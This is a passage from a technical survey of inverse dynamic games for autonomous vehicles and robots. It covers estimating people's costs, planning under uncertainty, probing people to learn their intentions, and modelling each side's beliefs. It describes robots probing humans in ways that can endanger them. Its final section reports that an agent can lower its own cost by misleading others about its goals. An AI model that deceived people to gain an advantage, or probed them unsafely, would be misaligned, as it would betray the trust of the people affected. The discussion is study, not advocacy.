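This result is the implicit function theorem. Sadigh's planner used the same argument to find how one driver's best reply changes with the car's plan, but here it applies to all the players' conditions together. It works only if the matrix ∂G/∂z is invertible. At the crossing, the matrix is not invertible when c = 1. The two best-response lines are then parallel, so they either never meet or coincide.

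With c = 0.5, the crossing's two conditions are

u_R + 0.5·u_H − 1 = 0

u_H + 0.5·u_R − b = 0

The matrix ∂G/∂z has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and ∂G/∂b is (0, −1). The formula gives du_R/db = −0.667 and du_H/db = 1.333. If b rises by 0.1, the pedestrian presses 0.133 harder, partly because the robot backs off by 0.067.

Now suppose the estimator starts from the wrong value of 0.667 for b. The game then predicts presses of 0.889 for the robot and 0.222 for the pedestrian, but both actually press 0.667. The prediction is 0.222 too high for the robot and 0.444 too low for her. The least-squares correction to b is

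(−0.222 × −0.667 + 0.444 × 1.333) / (0.667² + 1.333²) = 0.333

which brings b to 1. One step is enough here because the equilibrium is linear in b. With realistic vehicles, the estimator has to repeat the process many times.

### When the players react along the way

An estimator that assumes fixed plans will misestimate the costs of players who use feedback strategies. At the shared table, when both players use feedback strategies from a drift of 1, the worker pushes 0.528 and then 0.111, and the drift falls to 0.222 and then 0.056. The open-loop conditions give q_H = 1.9 from her first push and 2 from her second, and least squares over both gives 1.90. She pushes slightly less at first because she knows the robot will correct some of the remaining drift. An open-loop estimator therefore underestimates her dislike of drift, as does a single-agent method that treats the robot's pushes as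 fixed.

Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, built an estimator for feedback play. It works in rounds:

1. Solve the game with the iterative linear-quadratic method, using the current guesses for the weights and the starting state.
2. Compare the predicted motion with the sensor readings and adjust the starting state.
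3. Solve the game again and adjust the weights.

The exact gradient is hard to compute because the solver's linear and quadratic approximations change with the weights. Li and colleagues hold the approximations fixed while they differentiate. This shortcut seems to be good enough, since the mismatch with the readings fell steadily on average in their tests.

In one test, a simulated car tried to guide another into a particular lane. The sensors did not measure speed and recorded nothing about either car for 9 of the 40 time steps. Li and colleagues tested their method on ten recordings at each of ten noise levels. The costs it estimated predicted the true motion better than those from an earlier version of the open-loop method by Peters and colleagues, including from starting positions that were not in the data. But the simulated cars used feedback strategies, which favours a feedback estimator.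 With a real driver, a robot would not know whether the feedback or open-loop assumption was more accurate.

Li and colleagues also prove that quite different weights can produce identical motion, even without noise. At the shared table, swapping the robot's and the worker's drift weights leaves the table's movement unchanged, so an observer who cannot see their pushes cannot tell which has the larger drift weight.

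### When the players make mistakes

The methods so far treat any departure from equilibrium as sensor error. Maximum-entropy methods allow for randomness in the players' own choices. Many probability distributions over motions match the average feature values in a recording. These methods use the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. The result is the noisy-rationality formula, applied to whole motions instead of single actions.

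In *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) developed versions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning for cooperative, open-loop and feedback play. In each version, they estimate the cost weights that make the recorded motions most probable. An exact calculation would require summing over all possible motions, which takes too much computation, so they approximate the cost near the recorded motion with a quadratic. All versions require full recordings of states and actions, and the feedback version also requires the players' feedback rules, which they first estimate from the same data.

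The methods were tested on a simulated beam with a ball rolling along it, which two players tilted together. In the feedback test, the first player's true weight on the beam's tilt was 1, but the estimate was −0.375, which would mean the player prefers the beam tilted. The estimated weights still reproduced the motion closely. Without noise, the largest error was 1.3% of the peak value for the ball and beam, and 3.2% for the players' torques. A good match to the motion is therefore weak evidence that each weight is right.

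Noise made the results much worse. The Nash versions deteriorated once noise power exceeded about 1% of signal power. At about 3%, the largest torque error in the feedback version was as big as the largest true torque.

*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) makes randomness part of the equilibrium. Each player favours actions with a low expected future cost and allows for the other players' randomness, as in quantal response equilibrium. To learn the weights in each player's cost, the method simulates the game with its current estimates and compares the average features with those in the recordings. If the recorded players stay further apart than the simulated ones, it increases the penalty for closeness. It adjusts one player's weights at a time and then simulates the game again, because changing one player's costs affects how all of them act.

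In simulated encounters between two agents, the game method's weights matched the distribution of features under the true costs much more closely than those from single-agent inverse optimal control, which treated the other agents as obstacles. With three agents, the game method did better on tracking and collision avoidance, but in one of the two tasks the single-agent method matched every agent's control effort more closely.

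The more interesting test used 87 real merges at one motorway ramp in China. Mehr and colleagues treated the merging car and the car behind it as players, and the car in front as an obstacle. Over five seconds, the game method predicted positions better than the single-agent method. It did about as well as the intelligent driver model, a standard hand-designed formula for following another car, which the researchers had fitted to the same data. These are the averages:

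| | Recorded | Game method | Single-agent method | Intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car's speed (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Following car's speed (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Distance from merging car to car in front (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Distance from merging car to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The game method matched the speeds best but was the least accurate on the distance between the merging car and the car behind it, even though these were the two players in its game. Its error was 1.27 metres, compared with 0.44 for the single-agent method. Mehr and colleagues attribute the larger errors in distance to greater uncertainty. They also seem to have measured the errors on the same merges they used to learn the weights. The results support including the interaction when predicting where cars will be, but not the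 stronger claim that the method found what these drivers wanted.

### Estimating during the encounter

A robot in traffic has to update its estimate several times a second. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) does this with an unscented Kalman filter, which keeps a best guess and a measure of uncertainty and corrects both after each observation. The filter tries a small set of parameter values spread around the best guess, solves the game for each, and checks which best predicted the latest movement.

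Suppose the robot at the crossing starts with a best guess of 0.8 for b and a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter might test b at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the game predicts that the pedestrian will press 0.133, 0.4 and 0.667 respectively. She actually presses 0.667, which matches the prediction for b = 1.0.

If the sensor's standard deviation is 0.1, the filter raises the estimate by 0.66 for each unit she presses harder than predicted. She pressed 0.267 harder, so the new estimate is 0.975, and the estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.07.

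LUCIDGames solves its games with ALGAMES, in parallel on a 16-core processor. It updated 40 times a second with three cars and 10 times a second with four. It estimated each other car's preferred speed, preferred lane and aggressiveness, a parameter that sets the penalty for driving close to other cars. Over 50 simulations, the median error fell within 12 seconds by a factor of 100 for preferred speed, 20 for preferred lane and only 2 for aggressiveness.

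Aggressiveness is hard to estimate because the penalty for closeness is zero until the cars are near each other. Le Cleac’h and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, since aggressiveness does not affect the cars' motion until then. That is true for predictions made while the cars are far apart, but when they come close, the robot has to rely on its initial guess just when a mistake is most dangerous.

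The predictions still improved quickly. The error in a three-second forecast started at about 4 metres and, within about a second, fell close to that of a predictor that knew the true costs. Compared with assuming that every car continues straight at constant speed, the filter improved predictions slightly for overtaking and much more for merging. The filter assumes that the other drivers know everyone's costs, including the robot's, an assumption that a later section examines.

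*Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) avoids solving a game at every update. It returns to the residual method, but uses the optimality conditions for feedback play and treats the residuals as normally distributed noise. Each new measurement gives a few linear equations in the unknown weights. If the initial beliefs about the weights follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule updates them to a new normal distribution with a few matrix calculations, without storing old measurements.

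In a simulated game, researchers estimated one player's costs from the first 30 samples, about a third of a second of data, and predicted the next six seconds. They drew 10,000 sets of cost weights from the posterior, simulated the motion for each, and put a band around the results. With 99% confidence, at most 5.31% of motions drawn from the posterior would leave this band. The guarantee covers only motions drawn from the posterior, so a person whose costs do not fit the model could leave the band more often. The simulation also favoured the method, because the initial beliefs matched the distribution from which the researchers had drawn the true costs.

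The method needs measurements of the state, its rate of change and both players' actions. Measurement errors affect the equations' coefficients as well as the leftover noise, so the estimate can still be biased, as in the camera example. Bianchin and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

### How much a driver weighs other people's outcomes

The parameters so far describe what a person wants for herself. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, added social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how someone weighs her own outcome against another person's. In terms of costs, a driver with orientation φ minimises

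cos(φ)·J_own + sin(φ)·J_other

At an angle of 0 degrees, a driver considers only her own cost. At 45 degrees she weighs both drivers' costs equally, and at a negative angle she is willing to accept a higher cost herself to make the other driver worse off.

At the crossing, the pedestrian's best response becomes

u_H = b − c·(1 + tan φ)·u_R

Suppose b is 1 and φ is about 27 degrees, so that tan φ is 0.5 and she gives the robot's cost half as much weight as her own. If the robot considers only its own cost, it presses 0.8 and she presses 0.4. An estimator that assumes she is selfish would compute b = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. This underestimates her hurry because it ignores her consideration for the robot, an error similar to the single-agent estimator's. The robot could distinguish the two explanations by stopping, since a considerate pedestrian with b = 1 would then press 1 and a selfish one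 with b = 0.8 would press 0.8.

Schwarting and colleagues estimated each driver's social value orientation from observed motion and used it in a game-theoretic model to predict what the driver would do next. On recordings of American motorway traffic, including this orientation reduced the error in predicted trajectories by 25%. This is good evidence that drivers differ in a way that a purely selfish model does not capture, but weaker evidence that the difference is concern for others, because a driver who gives way out of caution may move much like one who gives way out of kindness.

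## Planning when several costs fit the observed motion

Different costs can produce exactly the same motion, in which case a robot cannot tell which costs are the true ones, however long it watches. If a cautious driver and a kind one gave way in the same manner, for example, better sensors would not help the robot tell them apart. Researchers call a cost parameter identifiable if the motion determines it.

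Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, the robot can set the overall scale of a person's cost arbitrarily. Ambiguity becomes a problem when different costs fit everything the robot has seen but predict different behaviour later.

Li and colleagues give an example that works like the shared table, except that the second person's effort counts double in her cost. If both people have a drift weight of 1, a drift of 1 shrinks to 0.340 and then to 0.136. It shrinks the same way if the weights are ½ and 2. Fixing the scale does not rule out either pair, because neither is a multiple of the other. But if the second person lets go before the last push, the first person removes half of the remaining drift with a weight of 1, and only a third with a weight of ½. Li and colleagues suggest a small penalty on large weights to reduce the number of answers. In this example it would favour 1 and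 1, even though the observed motion fits both pairs equally well.

Observed motion does not always reveal a driver's preference. A driver who wants to travel at 30 metres per second but is stuck behind a truck travelling at 20 must also travel at 20. An estimator that ignores the truck infers that she likes driving slowly, while one that includes it can infer only that she wants to go at least 20 metres per second.

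The crossing has the same problem when the robot doesn't know how sensitive the pedestrian is to it. If the robot's own c is still 0.5 and both players press 0.667, the pedestrian could be responsive, with b = 1 and c = 0.5 (1 − 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.667), or steady, with b = 0.8 and c = 0.2 (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.667). The responsive pedestrian would walk faster at an empty crossing but gives way more. Pressing 0.667 each is the Nash equilibrium with either pedestrian, so the robot can't tell which one it has met, however many such crossings it observes.

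### Keeping more than one answer

If many values of θ fit the observations equally well, a maximum-likelihood estimator's answer depends on where its search happened to start. Jain and colleagues show this for the oncoming car that may turn left at their intersection. They plotted how well each possible goal explained the other car's motion before it entered the intersection. The plot was nearly flat, because a car approaching the junction looks much the same whichever way it will go. In one run, the estimator settled on "straight" and the robot set off across the junction. By the time the other car turned, the robot could no longer avoid it. (A later section covers real crashes that followed overconfident predictions.)

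A Bayesian estimator keeps every plausible value and gives each a probability:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) · p(θ)

Here y is what the robot observed. The last factor, the prior, is the probability of each θ before that observation. Maximum likelihood amounts to treating all values of θ as equally probable beforehand. If half of all drivers turn left at this junction, and the motion so far is equally likely whether or not the driver will turn left, the posterior probability of a left turn stays at one half.

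Computing it in time is difficult. The robot isn't given a prior, and checking thousands of values of θ would mean solving thousands of games. The Kalman filter in LUCIDGames needs only a few games per update, but it represents uncertainty as a distribution with a single peak at the best guess. For a car that will go either left or straight, that peak may correspond to a place where no driver wants to go.

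Jain and colleagues do most of the work in advance with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Theirs has a game solver inside. Training repeats four steps:

1. An encoder network reads 15 time steps of positions and headings. It outputs a normal distribution over 16 hidden numbers, which have no physical meaning.
2. A decoder network turns a random draw from that distribution into a goal position for the other car.
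3. The game solver computes how both cars would move if that were the goal.
4. The training procedure compares this with the observed motion and adjusts both networks to shrink the difference, while keeping the hidden numbers close to a standard normal distribution.

The fourth step uses the implicit function theorem to compute how the equilibrium changes with the goal. The recordings don't need to be labeled with the drivers' true goals. Jain and colleagues trained the networks on 560 simulated episodes, which took about 14 hours on a 32-core desktop computer. After training, the robot can sample possible goals without the solver by running the encoder on its latest observations. It draws 1,000 goals in about 7 milliseconds. Drawing the hidden numbers from the standard normal distribution, instead of using the encoder, gives goals sampled from the learned prior.

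Another experiment tested the case of the stuck driver, with two simulated cars on a single-lane road and a new set of networks trained on 20,000 observations. When the rear driver wanted to go slower than the car in front, the posterior had one sharp peak at her true preferred speed. When the car in front held her up, her motion carried little information about that speed, and the posterior correctly stayed broad, with two peaks, close to the prior.

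### The price of a single guess

The main test was 1,500 simulated trials at the intersection. Each planner received the same kind of observations, except for one that ignored the other car's motion and drew a goal from the learned prior. These are the collision rates when the other car turned left:

| What the robot planned with | Other car arrived first | Robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
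| Most likely value in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A goal drawn from the prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Jain and colleagues counted a "collision" whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did in trials where the robot knew the other driver's goal. The collision rates therefore measure how often the cars got closer than that when the robot didn't know the goal, and the rate for the robot that knew the goal is zero by definition.

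When the other car arrived first, the maximum-likelihood planners did hardly better than the planner that ignored that car's motion. Starting the search from the prior barely helped, because the search still gave the prior no weight. Combining the prior with the observed motion gave most of the improvement, even when the robot then planned with a single value. The further gain from using the full posterior is less certain. The percentages in that column match 129 trials per planner, so the gap between 0.0% and 0.78% is probably one trial. The other column is better evidence for this gain.

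When the other car went straight, planning with the most likely value was the most efficient, and planning with the full posterior made the robot slightly too careful in a few cases. But when the other car turned left and the robot arrived first, planning with the most likely value was less efficient, because both cars sometimes entered together and then had to brake.

The other driver was simulated and played the same game that the robot was solving. The simulated driver's goals came from the same distribution as those in the training episodes, so the learned prior was about right. The trials are good evidence that a robot with an accurate prior should use it. But a real driver who stops to let out a passenger has a goal that no training episode contained, and the posterior could then assign high probability to the wrong goal.

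A camera can help before there is any motion to analyse. Jain and colleagues repeated the test in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics, and gave the encoder an overhead picture of the other car. As a stand-in for turn signals, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. Among left-turning cars that arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0% with pictures and 1.57% without. In a second version, colour did not indicate direction, but trucks could not turn left. The collision rate for left-turning cars was 0.58% with pictures and 1.73% without.

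With 500 simulations per method, each of those gaps is probably about two trials. The effect on steering is more convincing. With pictures, the robot recognised a truck at once and drove straight on, whereas without them it swerved away until the truck had passed. The researchers planted the clues in the pictures, so the tests show that the method can use such clues, but not how well a real car's appearance predicts where it will turn.

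### One start, several continuations

To plan with the full posterior, Jain and colleagues sorted the 1,000 goals into two groups and planned for both. Their planning method comes from *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023). That paper gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may walk on to the right or turn back to the left. The car can pass safely only behind her, so it needs a different path for each possibility.

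A contingency plan has one shared stretch, followed by a separate branch for each hypothesis about the person. The robot solves

minimise Σ p(θ) · J_R(θ)

subject to: the same actions under every θ before the branching time t_b

The branching time is when the robot expects to know which hypothesis is true. In each branch, the hypothetical pedestrian best-responds to the robot's path, so the solution is an equilibrium between the robot and all the hypothetical pedestrians.

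A later branching time makes the robot more cautious. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from a pedestrian who may step into its path. If her direction will be clear in one second, the car can hold its speed, because it would still have 20 metres to stop in and would need to brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared. If her direction will be clear in two seconds, holding speed would leave 10 metres and require hard braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the car should slow a little now. If her direction is never expected to become clear, the car has to start braking to a stop at once.

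Peters and colleagues' planner produces the same range of behaviour. If t_b is the first step, the branches share no actions, and the robot has to guess which one to follow. When both are equally likely, half of those guesses put it on a collision course. If t_b is at the end of the plan, the robot needs one sequence of actions that is safe whatever the pedestrian does, and it brakes hard because both sides of the road might be blocked. With t_b in between, it slows slightly and steers a little towards the side more likely to be open. Averaged over 70 starting positions for the pedestrian, plans that branched at step 5 of 25 had a lower cost than plans that never branched. They did especially well when she started mid-road, since she would have cleared it by the time the car arrived, whichever way she went.

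To estimate t_b, the planner computes how the robot's beliefs would change under each hypothesis if the person moved exactly as predicted. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which here is 1 when all hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when the robot is certain. For each hypothesis, it finds the first step at which entropy drops below 0.25 (about 96% certainty with two hypotheses), then uses the latest of these steps as its estimate.

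In simulations of the pedestrian and of a motorway overtaking manoeuvre, planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in under 1% of runs. The contingency planner also had lower costs than a planner that never expected to learn anything. Most of that advantage depended on the estimate of t_b. It shrank when the robot assumed it would know which hypothesis was correct at the next step, and grew when the researchers supplied the true t_b in hindsight. As in Jain and colleagues' trials, the simulated people followed one of the robot's hypotheses, and Peters and colleagues leave open how a robot should generate those hypotheses.

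A single branching time works poorly when two people reveal their intentions at different moments, because the robot must either commit before the later intention is clear or stay cautious after the earlier one is. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch once for each person. If two pedestrians may each go either way, the plan has four branches. All four share the opening stretch, then split into two pairs when the nearer pedestrian's direction becomes clear, and each pair splits again when the other pedestrian's does.

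In 100 simulated encounters, the robot got past both people safely and in time in 94, compared with 66 for a single branching time. Both versions succeeded in 62, so the single branching time succeeded alone in only four. The remaining failures mostly involved two people close together. Sometimes the robot slowed until it had no way through, and sometimes the solver did not converge and the robot came too close. Planning took 0.46 seconds per step on average, down from 1.72, but each simulated step lasted only 0.2 seconds. With four uncertain cars on a motorway, which gave 16 combinations, planning took 2.14 seconds.

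### Acting to find out

Contingency planners estimate when people will reveal their intentions but do not try to make this happen sooner. A robot can do that by probing, which means choosing an action to which people with different intentions would react differently.

Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing now sees the robot's move before she presses. Contact still occurs if the total exceeds 1.6.

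| Robot's press | Responsive pedestrian | Steady pedestrian | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.76 |

The equilibrium press is the only one that doesn't help the robot tell the two pedestrians apart. Easing off to 0 is more informative than pressing 1.2, because the pedestrians' presses then differ by 0.20 rather than 0.16. If the robot starts at even odds and its sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1, easing off and seeing a press of 1.00 makes it 88% sure that the pedestrian is responsive, while pressing 1.2 and seeing 0.40 makes it only 78% sure. Easing off is also safer, because pressing 1.2 leaves no margin with the responsive pedestrian and hits the steady one.

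Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a car that plans such probes. It weighs its ordinary cost against the expected fall in entropy:

λ · (ordinary cost) − (expected fall in entropy)

The weight λ sets how much driving well matters compared with learning, and the researchers chose its value by experiment. The car predicts reactions with the same driver model as Sadigh's earlier planner. The task was to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones, whom the researchers modelled as less averse to collisions. The planner produced three probes: nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of her, and inching into an intersection.

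Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried it in a driving simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately when it probed than when it only observed. When drivers did not react, it returned to its lane or braked less. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* later extended the method to drivers' intentions and found that probing made the car more efficient as well.

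Planners for lane changes, including the one in *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), still reward information in this way. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of the reward in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, so designers don't need a new formula for every motion model and estimator. They prove that the usual measure, the expected reduction in entropy, is a special case. A designer still has to decide how much progress to give up for a given amount of information.

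The crossing shows why that decision is hard. If the robot leads and knows that the pedestrian is responsive, its best press is 1.0, at a cost of −0.25. If it knows that she is steady, its best press is 0.75, at a cost of −0.225. If the two types are equally likely, the robot's average cost is −0.2375 when it knows her type. When it doesn't, its best single press is 0.846, at an expected cost of −0.2327. Knowing her type therefore improves the cost by about 0.005 per crossing, while probing by easing off to 0 gives up 0.233. The robot would have to meet her nearly 50 more times to recover that loss. With a large enough reward for information, it would stop for her anyway.

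In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) avoid a separate reward for gathering information. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures. Each branch at an early fork represents a different human reaction, which changes the robot's beliefs, so its later actions can depend on what it has learned. Information counts only if it improves those actions, so the robot probes only as far as probing lowers its expected total cost. This is called implicit dual control, because each action both moves the robot and gives it information. The tree grows exponentially, so the planner stops forking after a few steps.

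Hu and Fisac tested their planner on a simulated driver who might be distracted or focused and might prefer either lane. In one run, the robot approached along the middle of the road, which helped reveal her preferred lane and let it keep the option of passing on either side. When her preference changed six seconds in, the robot swerved right and avoided her, while all the planners that did not probe collided. In another run, a passive planner stayed behind a driver who would have let it through. Over sets of 100 trials, Hu and Fisac's planner had consistently lower costs than one with a tuned reward for gaining information.

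The planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious setting, which is reasonable compared with the other planners but far too high for a road. All the planners penalized collisions but did not rule them out. Planning took 0.48 seconds per step with one person and 4 seconds with three, both longer than the 0.2-second time step. The simulated drivers also chose their actions by solving a game.

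### When probing people is acceptable

A robot that minimizes only its own cost can choose the worse probe. At the crossing, the robot's cost function has no penalty for contact, so its average cost over the two pedestrians is lower if it presses 1.2 (−0.192) than if it eases off (0). Pressing gains information but leaves the responsive pedestrian worse off, with a cost of −0.08 instead of the −0.5 she would have if the robot eased off. The planner's cost function should therefore include her cost and a heavy penalty for contact.

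Even that depends on her reacting as one of the hypotheses predicts. A stricter rule is to probe only if it would be safe even if she didn't react. A pedestrian who never looks up presses at most 1, so the robot can press up to 0.6 without touching her. In that range, the robot always presses less than it would at the equilibrium.

Braking in front of a driver to see whether she is paying attention fails this test, because the inattentive drivers it is meant to find brake late. The car in the simulator study backed off only after the probe had begun. Sadigh and colleagues call safe exploration crucial and say they did not test whether people accept being probed.

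*Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) supports deciding whether to probe based on the situation. In three simulated driving scenarios where the robot car was slow or had plenty of room, probing made it more efficient and caused almost no near misses. In three others, where the robot car was moving fast and close to the human-driven car, a version that held back and let the human go first had significantly fewer near misses than one that probed regardless.

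Most people accept some probing, such as a driver nudging towards a gap to see whether someone will let them in. But a robot should first use less intrusive evidence, such as a turn signal or a colleague's answer to a simple question at the workbench. The colleague can also agree beforehand to an occasional light tug on a shared load. A stranger on a pavement hasn't agreed to any probing and gains little from helping the robot plan its route, so slowing down is about the most the robot can fairly try.

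A single reaction to a probe can also mislead. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a merge in which a probe first makes the other driver look more aggressive, and then her change of speed shifts the estimate towards neutral. Probing may also change how the person behaves. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a defensive driver may turn aggressive when a car tests her, and a pedestrian who notices that robots yield whenever they are uncertain may start to act more assertively.

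## When the person is also learning about the robot

While a robot learns a pedestrian's objective, she is also learning the robot's. How assertively she crosses depends on whether she expects the robot to yield. Most of the estimators described so far do not model her learning. They look for the cost parameter that makes her motion an equilibrium of the true game, in which she already knows the robot's cost. LUCIDGames makes this assumption, and Bianchin and colleagues still assumed in 2026 that both agents have reached a feedback Nash equilibrium by the time the robot starts observing.

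At the crossing, a = b = 1 and c = 0.5. Suppose the pedestrian takes the robot for a timid one, with a = 0.4. Write â for her estimate of a. She plays the equilibrium of the game she thinks she is in:

u_H = (b − c·â) / (1 − c²) = (1 − 0.2) / 0.75 = 1.067

She expects the robot to edge back slightly, with a press of −0.133. A robot that assumes she knows a = 1 reads her press as (b − 0.5)/0.75 = 1.067 and infers b = 1.3, so she seems to be in a great hurry. A robot that accounts for her actual belief about a reads it as (b − 0.2)/0.75 = 1.067 and correctly infers b = 1.

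The error is c·(a − â), here 0.3, and watching her for longer does not reduce it while her belief stays the same. At first the error does no harm, because both robots expect her to press 1.067 again and both respond with 0.467. But once she has learned that a is 1, she presses 0.667, while the first robot still expects 1.067 and makes way for her because it wrongly infers that she is in a hurry.

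### Tracking what the other believes

*How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) connects this problem to an incident Waymo reported, in which one of its cars got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never quite stopped as they approached. The car inferred that they wanted to go first and waited indefinitely. Ren and colleagues argue that a car has to infer the driver's goal together with what she thinks the car's goal is. Their method looks for the pairs of goal and belief that best explain her last action, and gives equal weight to pairs that explain it equally well.

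Many pairs of b and â may fit what the robot has observed. A press of 1.067 fits b = 1 with â = 0.4, b = 1.3 with â = 1, and every combination on the line between them. The robot therefore needs either more varied observations or some idea of what she believed at the start.

*When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines when the extra inference is worthwhile. The study simulated two cars approaching an intersection without signals, each either aggressive or not, with a shared initial belief about both. An "empathetic" car picks the most probable combination of types, even if that gets its own type wrong, because the other driver may be wrong about it too. A "non-empathetic" car fixes its own type at the true value. Empathy helped when the shared belief was wrong about both cars, for example when neither was aggressive but both drivers initially believed that both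 were. Empathy takes more computation because the car must track a probability for every combination.

Soltanian and Zhang extend the idea to continuous cost parameters and vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. In their algorithm, N-PACE, each agent keeps an estimate of the other's parameter and a running calculation of the other's estimate of its own. At every time step:

1. The agent solves the game with its own true parameter and its estimate of the other's, and carries out the first action.
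2. It solves the game again, replacing its own parameter with the value the other agent currently believes. This predicts what the other will do and what the other expects it to do.
3. It compares both predictions with what the two agents did, and corrects both estimates.

In its simplest form, the correction is

new estimate = old estimate − step size × (predicted action − observed action) × slope

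where the slope is how much the predicted action changes with the estimate. The simulations used a Bayesian version.

The crossing shows what this changes when both players start out wrong. Suppose each believes the other's parameter is 0.4, and each fully revises its estimate after every meeting. These are the presses, which are the same for both players:

| Meeting | Each assumes the other is informed | Each tracks the other's belief |
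|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.067 | 1.067 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.767 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.617 | 0.667 |

They collide at the first meeting either way, since neither has yet seen the other move. After that, the players who assume an informed partner overcorrect. Their estimates go from 0.4 to 1.3, 0.85 and 1.075, with each error half the size of the last and in the opposite direction. The players who track each other's beliefs estimate correctly from the second meeting on.

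Soltanian and Zhang saw similar overshooting in a simulated lunar lander. A "human" pilot controlled the craft's angle and knew only the horizontal position of the landing site, while an autopilot controlled the thrust and knew only the vertical position. When each treated the other as fully informed, they learned the wrong coordinates and landed in the wrong place. With N-PACE, both estimates converged to the true values and the craft finished closer to the target.

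In a simulated merge, each car started with an estimate that the other was very cautious, with a weight of 100 on keeping its distance. The true weights were 5 for the car in the lane and 80 for the car joining it. The cars collided when each treated its own weight as known to the other. With N-PACE, the merging car gave way, slightly later than it would have with full information. Soltanian and Zhang chose this case to show the danger, and note that biased estimates do not always lead to a collision.

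The 300 simulated intersection crossings are a fairer test, because the researchers drew both cars' aggressiveness at random. They also tried a version in which the cars acted to reveal their own aggressiveness, with three different weights on being understood:

| What the cars did | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Knew each other's costs | 0 |
| Assumed the other was fully informed | 12 |
| Used N-PACE | 4 |
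| Used N-PACE and revealed intent, weight 0.1 | 1 |
| Used N-PACE and revealed intent, weight 1 | 0 |
| Used N-PACE and revealed intent, weight 10 | 0 |

Soltanian and Zhang attribute the four remaining N-PACE collisions to the time the estimates take to converge. The drop from 12 collisions to 4 fits the theory, and the estimation errors also fell, but the last four rows differ by only a few runs.

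Every agent in these tests was simulated. Each knew the other's learning rule and starting estimate, so the two cars always held the same pair of estimates. A robot doesn't know either of these things about a pedestrian. If it thinks she started with â = 0.7 when she really started with 0.4, it infers b = 1.15, which removes only half of the original error. People may also take longer to settle than an encounter lasts. In an experiment by Hafs and colleagues with 20 people and an assistive robot, the robot's estimate of a typical participant's cost function took about 20 seconds to stabilise.

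### Acting to be understood

If the pedestrian learns from what the robot does, the robot can choose its actions partly for what they teach her. The last three rows of the table above come from adding a term to each car's cost:

η·(the other's estimate of my parameter − my true parameter)²

The weight η sets how much being understood counts in the car's planning. Computing a plan that accounts for the other car's learning over the whole encounter would take too long, so each car accounts only for how its next action will change the other's next estimate.

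At the crossing, suppose the pedestrian again believes that a = 0.4 and presses 1.067. She assumes that the robot knows b, so after seeing its press she revises her estimate of a to 0.75·u_R + 0.5. If the robot makes its best response of 0.467, she concludes that a is 0.85. With η = 1, it presses 0.573 instead, which raises her estimate to 0.93 but brings the total to 1.64, and they touch. The simulated cars avoided this because their costs also penalised closeness, which the crossing game's costs do not.

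*Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler case in which one agent knows everyone's cost functions and the others are unsure only of that agent's. The method first solves the game for every possible value of the unknown parameter, which gives a model of how the others will act and learn. It then adds the others' estimates of that parameter to the state, alongside positions and speeds, and finds the informed agent's best plan. The plan can therefore influence the others' beliefs just as it controls the vehicle's motion.

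In one test of the method, two robot arms lifted a pot, and one arm had to work out which handle the other was reaching for. The informed arm exaggerated its movement towards its handle, and the other arm identified the handle sooner than when the first arm played its equilibrium strategy. Each action took under 0.1 seconds to compute. In a lunar lander simulation, the pilot's preferred landing site changed partway through, and the same precomputed strategy quickly conveyed the new site to the autopilot.

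Like N-PACE, the method requires knowledge of the others' starting estimate and learning rule. Li and colleagues suggest replanning often to limit the damage when these are wrong.

### Acting to mislead

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an informed agent that cares only about its own task can reach a lower cost by influencing the others' estimates of its parameter than it could if everyone knew the true value.

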